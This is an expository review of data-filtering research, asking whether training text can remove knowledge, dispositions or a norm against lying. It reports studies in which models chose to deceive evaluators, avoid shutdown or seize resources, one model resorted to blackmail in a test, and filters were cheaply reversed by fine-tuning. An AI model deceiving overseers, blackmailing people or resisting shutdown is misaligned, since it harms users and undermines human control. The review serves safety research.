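Some newer methods use the target text during training instead of discarding it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and delete that part after training. In one experiment, they reserved one attention head in 32 in each layer, and a similarly small share of the layer's other units. Text labelled as target text updates only the reserved part. On some clearly harmless text, they switch the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole model as usual.

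The advantage shows when the labels are incomplete. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to delete their knowledge of Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. When a fifth were unlabelled, the largest model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After deletion, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million Spanish tokens. Most of what it had learned from the unlabelled stories was in the reserved part, because once the labelled stories had made that part good at Spanish, further Spanish mostly changed the same weights.

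In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, their method left the model worse at biology than filtering did, though it needed about 5% more computation. Their model and one trained with the stricter of two filters both needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to recover biology, compared with 50 for a model that had learned biology and then undergone unlearning. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea by giving each subject its own removable module, so that one model can serve different users with different subjects switched off.

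This would be useful for a norm, because nobody could label every passage that condemns lying. If the reserved part absorbed unlabelled condemnations as it absorbed unlabelled Spanish, the filter's misses would matter less. But Spanish has its own words and grammar, which make it easier for a model to handle separately. Liga and colleagues found that moral verdicts use the same attention heads as verdicts on hedges and table manners, so it is very uncertain whether condemnations of lying would collect in one part of the model.

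Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with a method they call suppression. They first drop the most medical documents, up to 20% of the corpus. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, they take one step that adjusts the weights to make the most medical of the dropped documents less probable. At the largest model size, suppression barely affected how well the models predicted general text.

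To compare methods, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. At about one billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, the one with token filtering needed 0.23 million, and the one with suppression needed 2.09 million, over 20 times as many as with filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, suppression required only three times as many tokens as filtering alone.

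These are large ratios between small amounts of text. Training on a hundred thousand tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, brought the filtered model level with a model trained on medical text throughout. Two million tokens is about twenty novels. Training on medical papers eventually overcame every method that Glarou and Jaggi tested.

Their figure for filtering can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used, because the two groups measured different things and used different model sizes and filters. A model can learn the style and common phrases of medical papers from a few dozen of them, and so predict such papers well, without learning the facts tested in an exam. The 7000-fold slowdown describes how little the model has learned, not how hard it is to teach, which is why token filtering lasted only about twice as long as document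 filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's fine-tuning test.

Suppression and localization would suit a developer who only wants to remove the norm. They are much less useful for testing whether a model would arrive at the norm without being taught it, because both methods train the model on the target text. Suppression trains the model to assign low probability to condemnations of lying, which is different from never training on them.

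### Eighty dollars to undo it

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in a study with the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, put a dollar cost on reversing a filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* covers models trained on proteins instead of prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and the models learn by filling in hidden letters. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and some without the proteins of viruses.

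Filtering made models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. As in the experiments on medicine, the effect grew with model size. The researchers also tested whether the models could predict how a mutation affects a protein. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved 99% as much as unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones. At the largest size, one family of viruses accounted for more than three quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, mainly because unfiltered models predicted that family best.

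Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. Full recovery cost 47 to 79 dollars of computing time for the largest model, and less for the smaller ones. They estimate that somebody with suitable data could also reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for under 100 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They concede that a few thousand extra training steps cost an attacker very little, but argue that the main obstacle will be getting good training data. The exam and document collections they borrowed had cost over 200,000 dollars to make. Protein sequences are mostly public, so that obstacle hardly exists for protein models. The AI company Scale also reports, from joint work with several universities and safety groups, that hazardous knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biological models, where common techniques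 can recover it.

The filtered model performed worse until someone trained it on the missing proteins, so its recovery with little further training doesn't mean that the filter failed. The recovery shows that a model with good general knowledge of proteins can learn one more group of them quickly.

When the researchers in the protein study removed only some families of viruses, the models generally became worse at those families and not at others. It seems that a model learns each family mostly from its own examples and can't reconstruct a missing one from the indirect evidence in related families. The mutation task was an exception. Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter was never meant to exclude. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered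 model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

### What a moral norm has in common with these targets

Data about biology, medicine and viral proteins is easy to identify. A word list was enough for the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* because people rarely name laboratory techniques unless they are discussing laboratory work. Protein databases record which organism each protein comes from. The norm against lying has some vocabulary of its own, such as "perjury" and "deceitful", but most of the words that express it are commonly used for other purposes.

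*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment techniques, makes a similar division. It describes keyword filters as suited to specific facts and events, and model-based filters as able to remove more abstract concepts or viewpoints but requiring more technical effort. Model-based filters may be able to remove viewpoints, but none of the experiments above did so.

Specialist words also help a model recognize the filtered subject after training. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, though they were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. The researchers think the models had learned to separate words they had trained on from words they hadn't. They add that this wouldn't work for toxic language, because a model will have seen the same words in innocent sentences. It wouldn't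 work for lying either, because a model trained without condemnations of lying would still have seen "told", "believed" and "sorry" millions of times.

Factual knowledge is also supposed to be easier to filter out because it comes from few documents, and O'Brien and colleagues base their distinction between knowledge and propensities partly on this. Medicine suggests that the number of documents matters less than it seems. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of an educational corpus to filter out medicine, yet their models could still predict general text. Medicine can be filtered out because most of it appears in passages about medicine, which a filter can remove whole. Condemnation of lying is spread through text on other subjects, so a filter that removed a fifth of the corpus might still leave a passage about a horse dealer whom nobody trusts.

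Of these features, an agreed test is the one a norm could come closest to having. Researchers could write a few hundred pairs of stories like the two car sales, identical except for the lie, and have people rate them. A model without the norm should prefer the honest version about half the time. But experts wrote the WMDP-Bio exam, and it still turned out to reward picking the longest answer. The stories could have a similar flaw if, for example, the dishonest versions also tended to end unhappily.

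It is harder to test whether filtering has removed a norm than whether it has removed biology knowledge, because the prompt is more likely to reveal the norm. A tester can ask about a laboratory technique without including the answer, and O'Brien and colleagues could withhold the abstract. But a story about a lie has to include the lie, and usually someone it harms. Filtered models could use an abstract when it was in the prompt, so a tester couldn't easily tell whether a model already had the norm or worked it out from the story.

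A norm also wouldn't be protected by the expense of the data needed to restore it, as hazardous biology may be. The children's section of any library has suitable text, and ordinary post-training would supply more. People could restore the norm without meaning any harm. If it came back as quickly as the ability to predict medical papers did, a novel's worth of example conversations could be enough.

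## Experiments that filter out dispositions

The closest evidence on values comes from attempts to filter out a disposition, meaning a tendency to judge or act in a certain way, such as insulting people or helping with harmful requests. Most of these attempts have been less successful than those on biology and medicine.

O'Brien and colleagues' own filter had worked, so they noticed the contrast with two other groups, which had filtered toxic or harmful text out of pretraining data. Even after safety training, those groups' filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues attacked one group's models by fine-tuning them, and the filtered models didn't consistently resist better than the unfiltered ones.

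This contrast leads them to suspect that filtering suppresses precise knowledge but not dispositions. A model can be rude, or agree to a harmful request, without any specific knowledge. They call this explanation speculation, and their own filter never targeted a disposition.

Their proposal narrows an idea from the two other groups, who suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. If so, stories about liars help teach honesty, and filtering them out might make a model less honest without removing its knowledge of the norm.

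### Taking harmful text out, and putting it in

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of a web corpus. Classifiers scored each document from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). One model trained on everything and another only on documents that scored 0. Further models also trained on rewritten versions of harmful documents. A language model turned the milder ones into explanatory text, such as a parent telling a child about lynching, and the worst ones into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request. It then turned the refusals into moral lessons styled like educational web pages.

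All the models went through the same assistant training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Immediately afterwards, almost none of them complied with such requests. Even harmless fine-tuning tends to make models refuse less often, so Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured how often each one complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
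|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten milder documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |

Filtering made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. They may be right, but filtering also removed other material. They warn that training only on the safest documents risks losing a good deal of factual coverage, and a model that understands less about a request may also be worse at recognising that it should refuse. They credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, but in their figures the refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points and the lessons by 5.1.

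The lessons are still the part of the experiment closest to a moral norm. Adding text that explains why certain conduct is wrong changed how a model behaved two training stages later. Maini and colleagues didn't try removing the moral explanations already in the corpus.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4, a cleaned web corpus, mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and kept the amount of clean text constant. They then had each model continue 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets and used an automatic rating service to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

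On the test set about demographic groups, the model trained on clean text scored 41.4, and the one trained on 10% 4chan text scored 49.5. The order reversed when the researchers tried to make the models less toxic. One method, steering, finds the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way while the model writes. Weak steering lowered the clean model's score to 36.3 and the 4chan model's to 16.3. Training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered them to 38.9 and 27.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations left them almost equal, at 39.3 and 37.6, so the 4chan model's advantage depends on the method. That advantage also shrank when the 4chan share rose much above 10%.

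Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more features of text than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of feature *i* as the largest value of |*vᵢ · vⱼ*| over all other features *j*, where each *v* is a feature's direction, scaled to length one. If the value is near 1, suppressing the feature disturbs another. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by at least about 0.43. When the researchers gave this model more examples of a rare feature, that feature's entanglement fell. They think a model trained on clean text similarly represents toxicity in a way that is entangled with other features, which makes it harder to suppress without damage.

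If the goal is to remove honesty, this suggests that a partly successful filter could be worse than none, because it might leave a faint, muddled concept of lying that later methods have trouble targeting. However, this extrapolates a long way from small models and abusive forum posts.

The score of 41.4 shows that a model trained on C4, which others had already cleaned, still wrote a fair amount of toxic text when the prompt led that way. C4 isn't perfectly clean, and many of the prompts were toxic themselves, so the model may have needed to see only a little abuse in training to continue in the same vein.

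### Removing what people write about AI

Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI, from novels about rebellious computers to research papers on deceptive models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether this text makes a model behave like the AIs it describes. Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, also worked on this study.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered model, they used a word list to remove general discussion of AI and negative mentions of other intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.30% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 7.88% in a shorter final stage. They replaced the removed text by repeating some of the remaining documents. The filtered model still had some basic knowledge of AI, but its training text contained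 very little about how AI systems behave.

To measure behaviour, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The misaligned option would always help an AI pursue almost any goal of its own, for instance by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. They told the model being tested that it was an AI assistant and asked each question in eight formats, half of which reversed the order of the options.

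The researchers also trained models on unfiltered text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents describe AI systems facing situations like those in the article-based questions. The AI chooses the aligned action in one version and the misaligned action in the other, and each document explains why it avoided the alternative. The researchers wrote no such documents for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

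| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, aligned AI added | 4% | 4% |

Filtering with a word list therefore changed a disposition by 14 to 18 points, which is some evidence against the view that filtering works only on precise knowledge. The filter may have worked because this disposition, unlike honesty, concerns a subject with its own vocabulary. Most passages about AI behaviour contain "AI", "robot" or a similar word.

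The 31% could come from a bad disposition that the filter failed to remove, from guessing, or from both, and the questions can't distinguish these. Each question had two options, and the researchers presented the options in both orders, so a model that guessed or always chose the first option would choose the misaligned action half the time. If the filtered model firmly preferred the aligned action on 38% of the article questions and guessed on the other 62%, it would score 31%. It would get the same score if it firmly preferred the misaligned action on 31% of the questions and the aligned one on the rest. The unfiltered model's 45% is also close to the 50% expected from guessing. The fall from 45% to 31% could therefore mean that the model became less inclined to misbehave, or that it became less confused about what an AI assistant would do.

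The filter removed both favourable and unfavourable portrayals of AI, so the fall in misaligned choices is the net effect of losing both and doesn't show that the unfavourable portrayals caused those choices. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions.

The filtered model still preferred the aligned action, choosing it on 69% and 78% of the questions, even though filtering had removed most of the text about AI from its training data. Some of this preference may come from passages that the word list missed. The answer options also contain clues. In the question about the successor, the misaligned action involves deceiving evaluators, and ordinary prose contains plenty of evidence about what people think of deception. If the preference comes from that evidence, a general norm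 about human conduct substituted for the missing text about AI.

A personality test complicates this explanation. On questions about traits such as psychopathy, the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one and closer to chance. Tice and colleagues think this was because it didn't know how an AI system was supposed to behave. If ordinary morality had simply filled the gap, it would probably have helped here too, since one sample question includes hacking into a rival's business as an option.

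The researchers also tried teaching good behaviour through fiction. They rewrote public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the hero a steadfast AI companion, and added these to the last stage of training on filtered text. The novels worked much less well than the invented documents about high-stakes decisions. This is mildly encouraging for filtering, because norms are hardest to remove from stories. But the novels may have done worse because they had little in common with test questions about topics such as deceiving evaluators, which the invented documents closely resembled.

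### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues gave their four main models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They then asked the article questions again. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with aligned documents 9% of the time. The model with aligned documents also did substantially better than the filtered model.

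Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that Li and colleagues' explanation may apply here too: early exposure makes the behaviour easier to correct later. Post-training also made the model with aligned documents slightly worse. The safety examples used in post-training dealt mostly with people misusing a model, whereas the questions were about AI systems seeking power or deceiving their developers.

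The timing of the added text made little difference. When the researchers included aligned documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout.

The models are small, the questions are artificial, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between 45% and 9%, but it could more easily explain the differences of a few points between some of the post-trained models.

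### Filtering the examples used in fine-tuning

Post-training data should be easier to filter than a pretraining corpus, because there is far less of it and a language model can read every example. Rosser and Lee tried this in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, using OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 conversations and picked seven habits to remove, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal and refusing harmful requests.

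The researchers scored every example for its likely contribution to each habit. Their methods ranged from asking a language model to read the example to estimating mathematically how much the example had influenced the trained weights. They then removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and fine-tuned again. For nearly every habit, this reduced the behavior no more than removing the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet removing the top-scoring 10% didn't stop the model from telling people that their feelings were valid. Deleting every bold marker from the training examples didn't make the model use bold type less often either.

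Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, and most of the habits still appeared. They suspect that the model had already learned an assistant character with these habits from assistant-like text late in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on almost any assistant conversations then brings out the whole character.

Refusal was the exception. Fine-tuning on the coding problems alone didn't produce it, removing the high-scoring examples reduced it, and adding those examples to the coding problems restored it. The model seems to have learned refusal during fine-tuning, from examples that a classifier could recognise.

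Rosser and Lee got an even clearer result on a test case they built themselves. Training a model on bad advice in one area can make it behave badly in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of general questions. When they removed a random half of the examples, the rate was still 13.9%. When they used a language model to choose which half to remove, 97.3% of the financial advice was removed and the rate fell to zero, although 163 bad examples remained.

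Filtering can therefore remove a broad disposition, even if it misses some of the evidence, when all the evidence comes from one recognisable batch of text. This suggests that success may depend on how widely the evidence is spread and whether the model already has the trait, rather than on whether the target is a fact or a tendency, the distinction O'Brien and colleagues drew. Honesty looks hard to filter out by this standard too, because evidence of it appears in most writing about people.

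Rosser and Lee approximated real post-training using 1% of the usual data and adjusting only a small set of added weights. Their model gave usable assistant answers about half the time, compared with 98% for the published version. Some of the habits may have been hard to filter because the model had barely learned them.

### Changing the author of the examples

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a June 2026 Google DeepMind post that Engels worked on, examines where such traits come from. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the training stage that uses example conversations. Another model, the teacher, often writes the answers that the new model learns to imitate. The post studies three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

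They took 10,000 prompts from the data used for OLMo 3 and fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the teacher, the model that wrote the answers. When the teacher was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the blackmail and the doubts about the date persisted. Both traits largely disappeared when they used the OLMo developers' answers, which came from two other models. The distress depended more on the choice of prompts than on the teacher.

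The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. For the doubts about the date, they picked out 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, 540 where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the OLMo ones removed the corresponding trait, even though Gemini had written all the other answers. Dropping the same prompts had almost no effect.

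A filter can only drop examples, and dropping them failed here. The researchers describe neighbouring behaviour as leaking in to fill the gap. They can't tell whether the leak comes from milder instances of the trait that nobody flagged (roughly, missed evidence) or from the model inferring what sort of assistant would have written the remaining answers (roughly, indirect evidence).

### Subliminal learning

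Another candidate is subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through text that appears unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone, so a filter for mentions of cats would have found nothing to remove. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

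Google DeepMind defines the effect as requiring a shared initialization, meaning that teacher and student started from the same weights. Roughly, this matters because the numbers carry faint traces of how the teacher's weights differ from that starting point. A student with the same starting point can pick up those differences, including the liking for cats, by imitating the numbers. In a student that started from other weights, the traces would not correspond to anything in particular.

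This condition makes subliminal learning a poor explanation for the Gemini results. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different initializations, but the traits still passed between them. The student's scores also didn't track the teacher's in any simple way, as they were lower for doubts about the date and higher for blackmail. The title of the 2026 paper suggests a further restriction involving LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

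Subliminal learning is an even less likely explanation for a norm that survives filtering of the pretraining corpus, because people wrote most of that text. Some of it may come from other AI systems, but a new model normally starts from fresh random weights, so it wouldn't share their initialization. The risk is greater in post-training, where a developer might fine-tune a filtered base model on answers from a sibling model that still had the norm.

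### Deleting a value or outweighing it

The interventions that worked best in these experiments replaced the unwanted trait with another. Deleting text leaves a model without guidance on some situations, so it falls back on whatever else it has learned. Adding contrary text provides that guidance. Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices to 9% this way, while keeping all the text about hostile robots in the corpus. Filtering out that text as well lowered the rate by only another five percentage points.

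A developer who cares only about behaviour would therefore do better to outweigh a value than to delete it. To get a monitoring model that informs on other models, the developer could write thousands of documents in which an AI reports a colleague's misconduct and explains why. If Li and colleagues' results carry over from toxicity, it might even help to leave the usual contempt for informers in the corpus, so that the model has a clear concept of it for later training to counteract. However, Tice and colleagues found that their aligned documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, so a later round of narrow, bad training could still undo their effect.

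However, outweighing a norm in the training text doesn't remove a model's knowledge of it. Tice and colleagues' documents often show an AI considering the misaligned action before rejecting it, so the model is trained on descriptions of misconduct as it learns to avoid it. Similarly, a model trained on essays praising lying might rate the honest and dishonest car sales equally and still predict that the buyer will be furious about the brakes.

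Like suppression, adding contrary text invalidates the test, because a model that approved of lying would only be repeating what it learned from the added documents.

Deletion can have the same effect by accident. If a filter removes condemnations of lying but leaves swindlers' boasts, advice on bluffing and jokes about gullible customers, the remaining text is more favourable to lying. A model trained on it might come to favour lying, although the experimenter wanted it to be neutral. Tice and colleagues avoided this problem by removing nearly everything about AI, both good and bad. For honesty, this would mean removing nearly all text that discusses lying or contains lies.

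## What slips past filters: evidence from contamination audits

No filter would remove all the direct evidence of a moral value from a model's training text. Even a tiny miss rate leaves a great deal of it in a corpus of ordinary size.

### Small error rates in a large corpus

Suppose a corpus contains 500 million documents and 2% of them, or 10 million, express the norm against lying. (Both numbers are made up for illustration.) A filter with 99% recall leaves 100,000 of those documents in place, and a filter with 99.9% recall leaves 10,000. If each remaining document contains one 20-word sentence condemning lies, the first filter leaves two million words of such text, about as much as twenty novels, and the second leaves 200,000 words, about as much as two.

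It's uncertain whether a model would learn the norm from that much text. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, about one novel's worth of medical papers undid the effect of a document filter, but the model was trained on those papers all together, after pretraining. The twenty novels would be scattered through the corpus a sentence at a time. On the other hand, when Shilov and colleagues filtered Spanish stories out of a bilingual corpus, the filter became much less effective if it missed even a few stories.

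Raising a filter's recall usually lowers its precision. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* has 44% precision at 98% recall, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. Disapproval of lying is harder to recognise than biology, and a filter for it might do worse. The table shows the effects of different error rates in the imaginary corpus.

| Documents expressing the norm | Recall | Precision | Documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
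|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million (2%) | 99% | 44% | 100,000 | 12.6 million |
| 10 million (2%) | 99.9% | 10% | 10,000 | 89.9 million |
| 100 million (20%) | 99% | 44% | 1 million | 126 million |

If a developer also counts stories, excuses and presuppositions as expressions of the norm, the filter removes a total of 225 million documents, or 45% of the corpus (last row).

Researchers disagree about how much such a loss matters. Rathi and Radford filtered out as much as half of all tokens in some of their runs, and they expect a large enough model to learn the harmless material from the rest. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) studied filters meant to improve the quality of web text. He argues that filters which help small training runs may eventually give worse results than using all the text, because larger runs need more data. Neither studied a filter that removes mostly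 text about how people treat one another, which text on other subjects could hardly replace.

The recall figure would be hard to trust. To check a claim of 99.9%, a developer needs thousands of documents that people have labelled as expressing the norm, since a filter with that recall would miss only about three in 3,000. If such documents make up 2% of the corpus, people would have to read about 150,000 random documents to find 3,000. Readers will also overlook some that express the norm. If they miss one in five, and the classifier trained on their labels misses the same kinds of document, a filter with a measured recall of 99% misses 2.08 million documents instead of 100,000.

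### Matching thirteen words

Developers have had more practice removing benchmark questions than any other kind of text. Benchmarks are published tests of what models can do, and a model trained on the questions and answers can score well from memory. Researchers call this contamination, and many have audited training corpora to see how much remains.

The usual method, which OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, searches each training document for any run of 13 consecutive words that also appears in the benchmark. A 40-word question contains 28 overlapping runs, and one match is enough to flag a document. Two writers seldom produce the same 13 words by coincidence, so a match usually means copying. The search also takes little enough computation to run on a whole corpus.

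*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the training data collected by Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. The collection began as 25.25 trillion tokens in 18.71 billion documents from 152 open datasets. The team first removed duplicates, which made up 2.13 trillion tokens. They then removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, which took out another 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the original total.

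*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) audited four well-known corpora for questions from 12 benchmarks by looking for matching 13-word sequences. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the questions matched anything in any corpus. The highest figure was 11.25%, for the BoolQ benchmark in the FineWeb-Edu corpus. The audit searched at most a million documents from each corpus, so the complete corpora would contain more matches.

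Text that matches a benchmark doesn't always contain the answers. BoolQ, for example, asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and a web page can contain the passage without the answer. Removing matching text doesn't always change scores much, either. Kim and colleagues raised a model's scores by selecting training documents whose vocabulary resembled that of the benchmarks. In one comparison, the average gain was 4.13 percentage points. When they removed the documents with 13-word matches and repeated the selection and training, 3.40 points of the gain remained. Most of the benefit therefore came from documents that a 13-word search would not flag.

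Of the 12 benchmarks, SocialIQA is the closest to a test of norms because it asks about everyday social situations. Almost none of its questions matched text in the training corpora, but models scored higher on it when their training corpus had a vocabulary more similar to the benchmark's.

### Paraphrase and translation

The 13-word search is easy to defeat by accident. Changing the 13th, 26th and 39th words of a 40-word question leaves no run of 13 words intact, although any reader would still recognise the question. A full paraphrase shares even less wording with the original.

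*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) measures how many reworded benchmark questions remain in the training data of Olmo 3. The model's developers publish this data and had already removed benchmark questions from it by the usual methods. The paper looks for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that would teach a model to solve a test problem even though the wording differs. For example, one test problem asks for a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a program that does this by another procedure, with different variable names and a different description.

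To find these duplicates, the researchers turned each test problem and each training text into a vector that represents its meaning, then picked the training texts closest to each problem. A language model judged whether each candidate was a duplicate. They searched all the post-training data but only 1% of the pretraining data. Even so, they found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

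They then ran the standard removal methods on the duplicates they had found. Matching 13-word runs would have removed 6.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP ones. All the methods together, including those published by several leading developers, would have removed 10.87% and 0.57%. These filters therefore had a recall below 11% on reworded text, even though the benchmark problems they were checking for were written out in full. Exact copies can get through as well. At least 49.5% of the problems in a logic benchmark called ZebraLogic appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets, an error that its developers have since fixed.

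Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether models learn from the leftover duplicates. They used MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as short stories, which had no duplicates in the data they searched. They reworded half its problems and mixed the results into ordinary fine-tuning data, with four versions of each problem per 10,000 examples. This was their estimate of the natural rate of duplicates for MBPP. Three models fine-tuned on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the problems than the same models fine-tuned on clean data. In a separate experiment, training on texts that were close to MuSR problems in meaning, but not duplicates, produced almost no gain.

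The reworded problems helped the model with problems they didn't duplicate. The same might happen with a norm, so that a few missed passages about Paul and the flat affect a model's verdict on the car sale. But the gains mostly didn't carry over to other similar benchmarks, and one of the comparison tests was so hard that the model was close to guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about how far such learning spreads.

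Some developers now use a language model to paraphrase web pages as tutorials or questions and answers, which gives them more training text from the same material. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) includes an audit of such text, which flagged any document that shared ten consecutive words with a benchmark question. In the worst case, it flagged 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents, or 0.057%, and the paper concludes that contamination is negligible. But paraphrasing breaks up runs of ten words even when it preserves the content, so the count would be low even if benchmark content had survived the rewriting.

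A translation shares almost no words with the original. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) translated three English benchmarks into seven languages, trained two models on the translations until the models had memorised them, and then tested the models on the original English questions. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, rose from 63.8% to 80.6% when it was trained on the Spanish version, and to 68.1% when it was trained on the Korean version. Training on the French version of a mathematics benchmark raised its score on the English original from 42.0% to 95.1%. A few scores on a science benchmark fell, which the researchers attributed to poor translations.

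Yao and colleagues also tried three existing methods for detecting contamination, which examine a model's output for signs that it has memorised a test. One checks how much of a question's text the model can reproduce. Llama 3 reproduced 73% of MMLU after training on the English questions, but only 2% after training on the Spanish ones, less than before any of this training. The other two methods missed nearly all the translated cases. These results show that a filter for lying would have to work in every language the corpus contains, even if the developer only cares about the model's judgments in English. Because the contamination was deliberate and extreme, the experiment doesn't show how often translated questions turn up by accident.

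### Other languages in English corpora

Foreign-language text in an English corpus is a closer parallel to a norm than benchmark questions, which are a compact set that can be listed. Like a norm, foreign-language text appears in small amounts in all sorts of documents, and nobody has a list of it.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran an automatic language detector on every line of five corpora that developers had treated as English, and on 14% of a sixth, C4. They found between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens per corpus. These tokens were always a small share of the text, making up 0.78% of the training data for RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, and 0.22% for T5, another English model. T5's corpus, C4, had already passed through a filter meant to exclude other languages.

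The researchers read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus to see what had got through. Most were entirely in a foreign language. Others switched language partway, gave a translation, or mentioned a foreign name in an English sentence. The detector also flagged some English by mistake. About a quarter of the lines it flagged in a corpus of stories were plain English, often short dialogue, and elsewhere it flagged a remark about buzzards in heavy dialect. A filter for condemnations of lying would probably have trouble with dialogue too, since that is where people accuse each other of lying.

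Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested the English models in about fifty other languages. When labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on, RoBERTa did better in languages that appeared more often in its training text, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 for its two sizes, though no single foreign language made up more than 0.15% of that text. Grammatical similarity to English mattered less. This is only a correlation, and the researchers say the obvious next step would be to retrain the models on text verified to be entirely English. They doubt that anyone could produce enough such text from the web.

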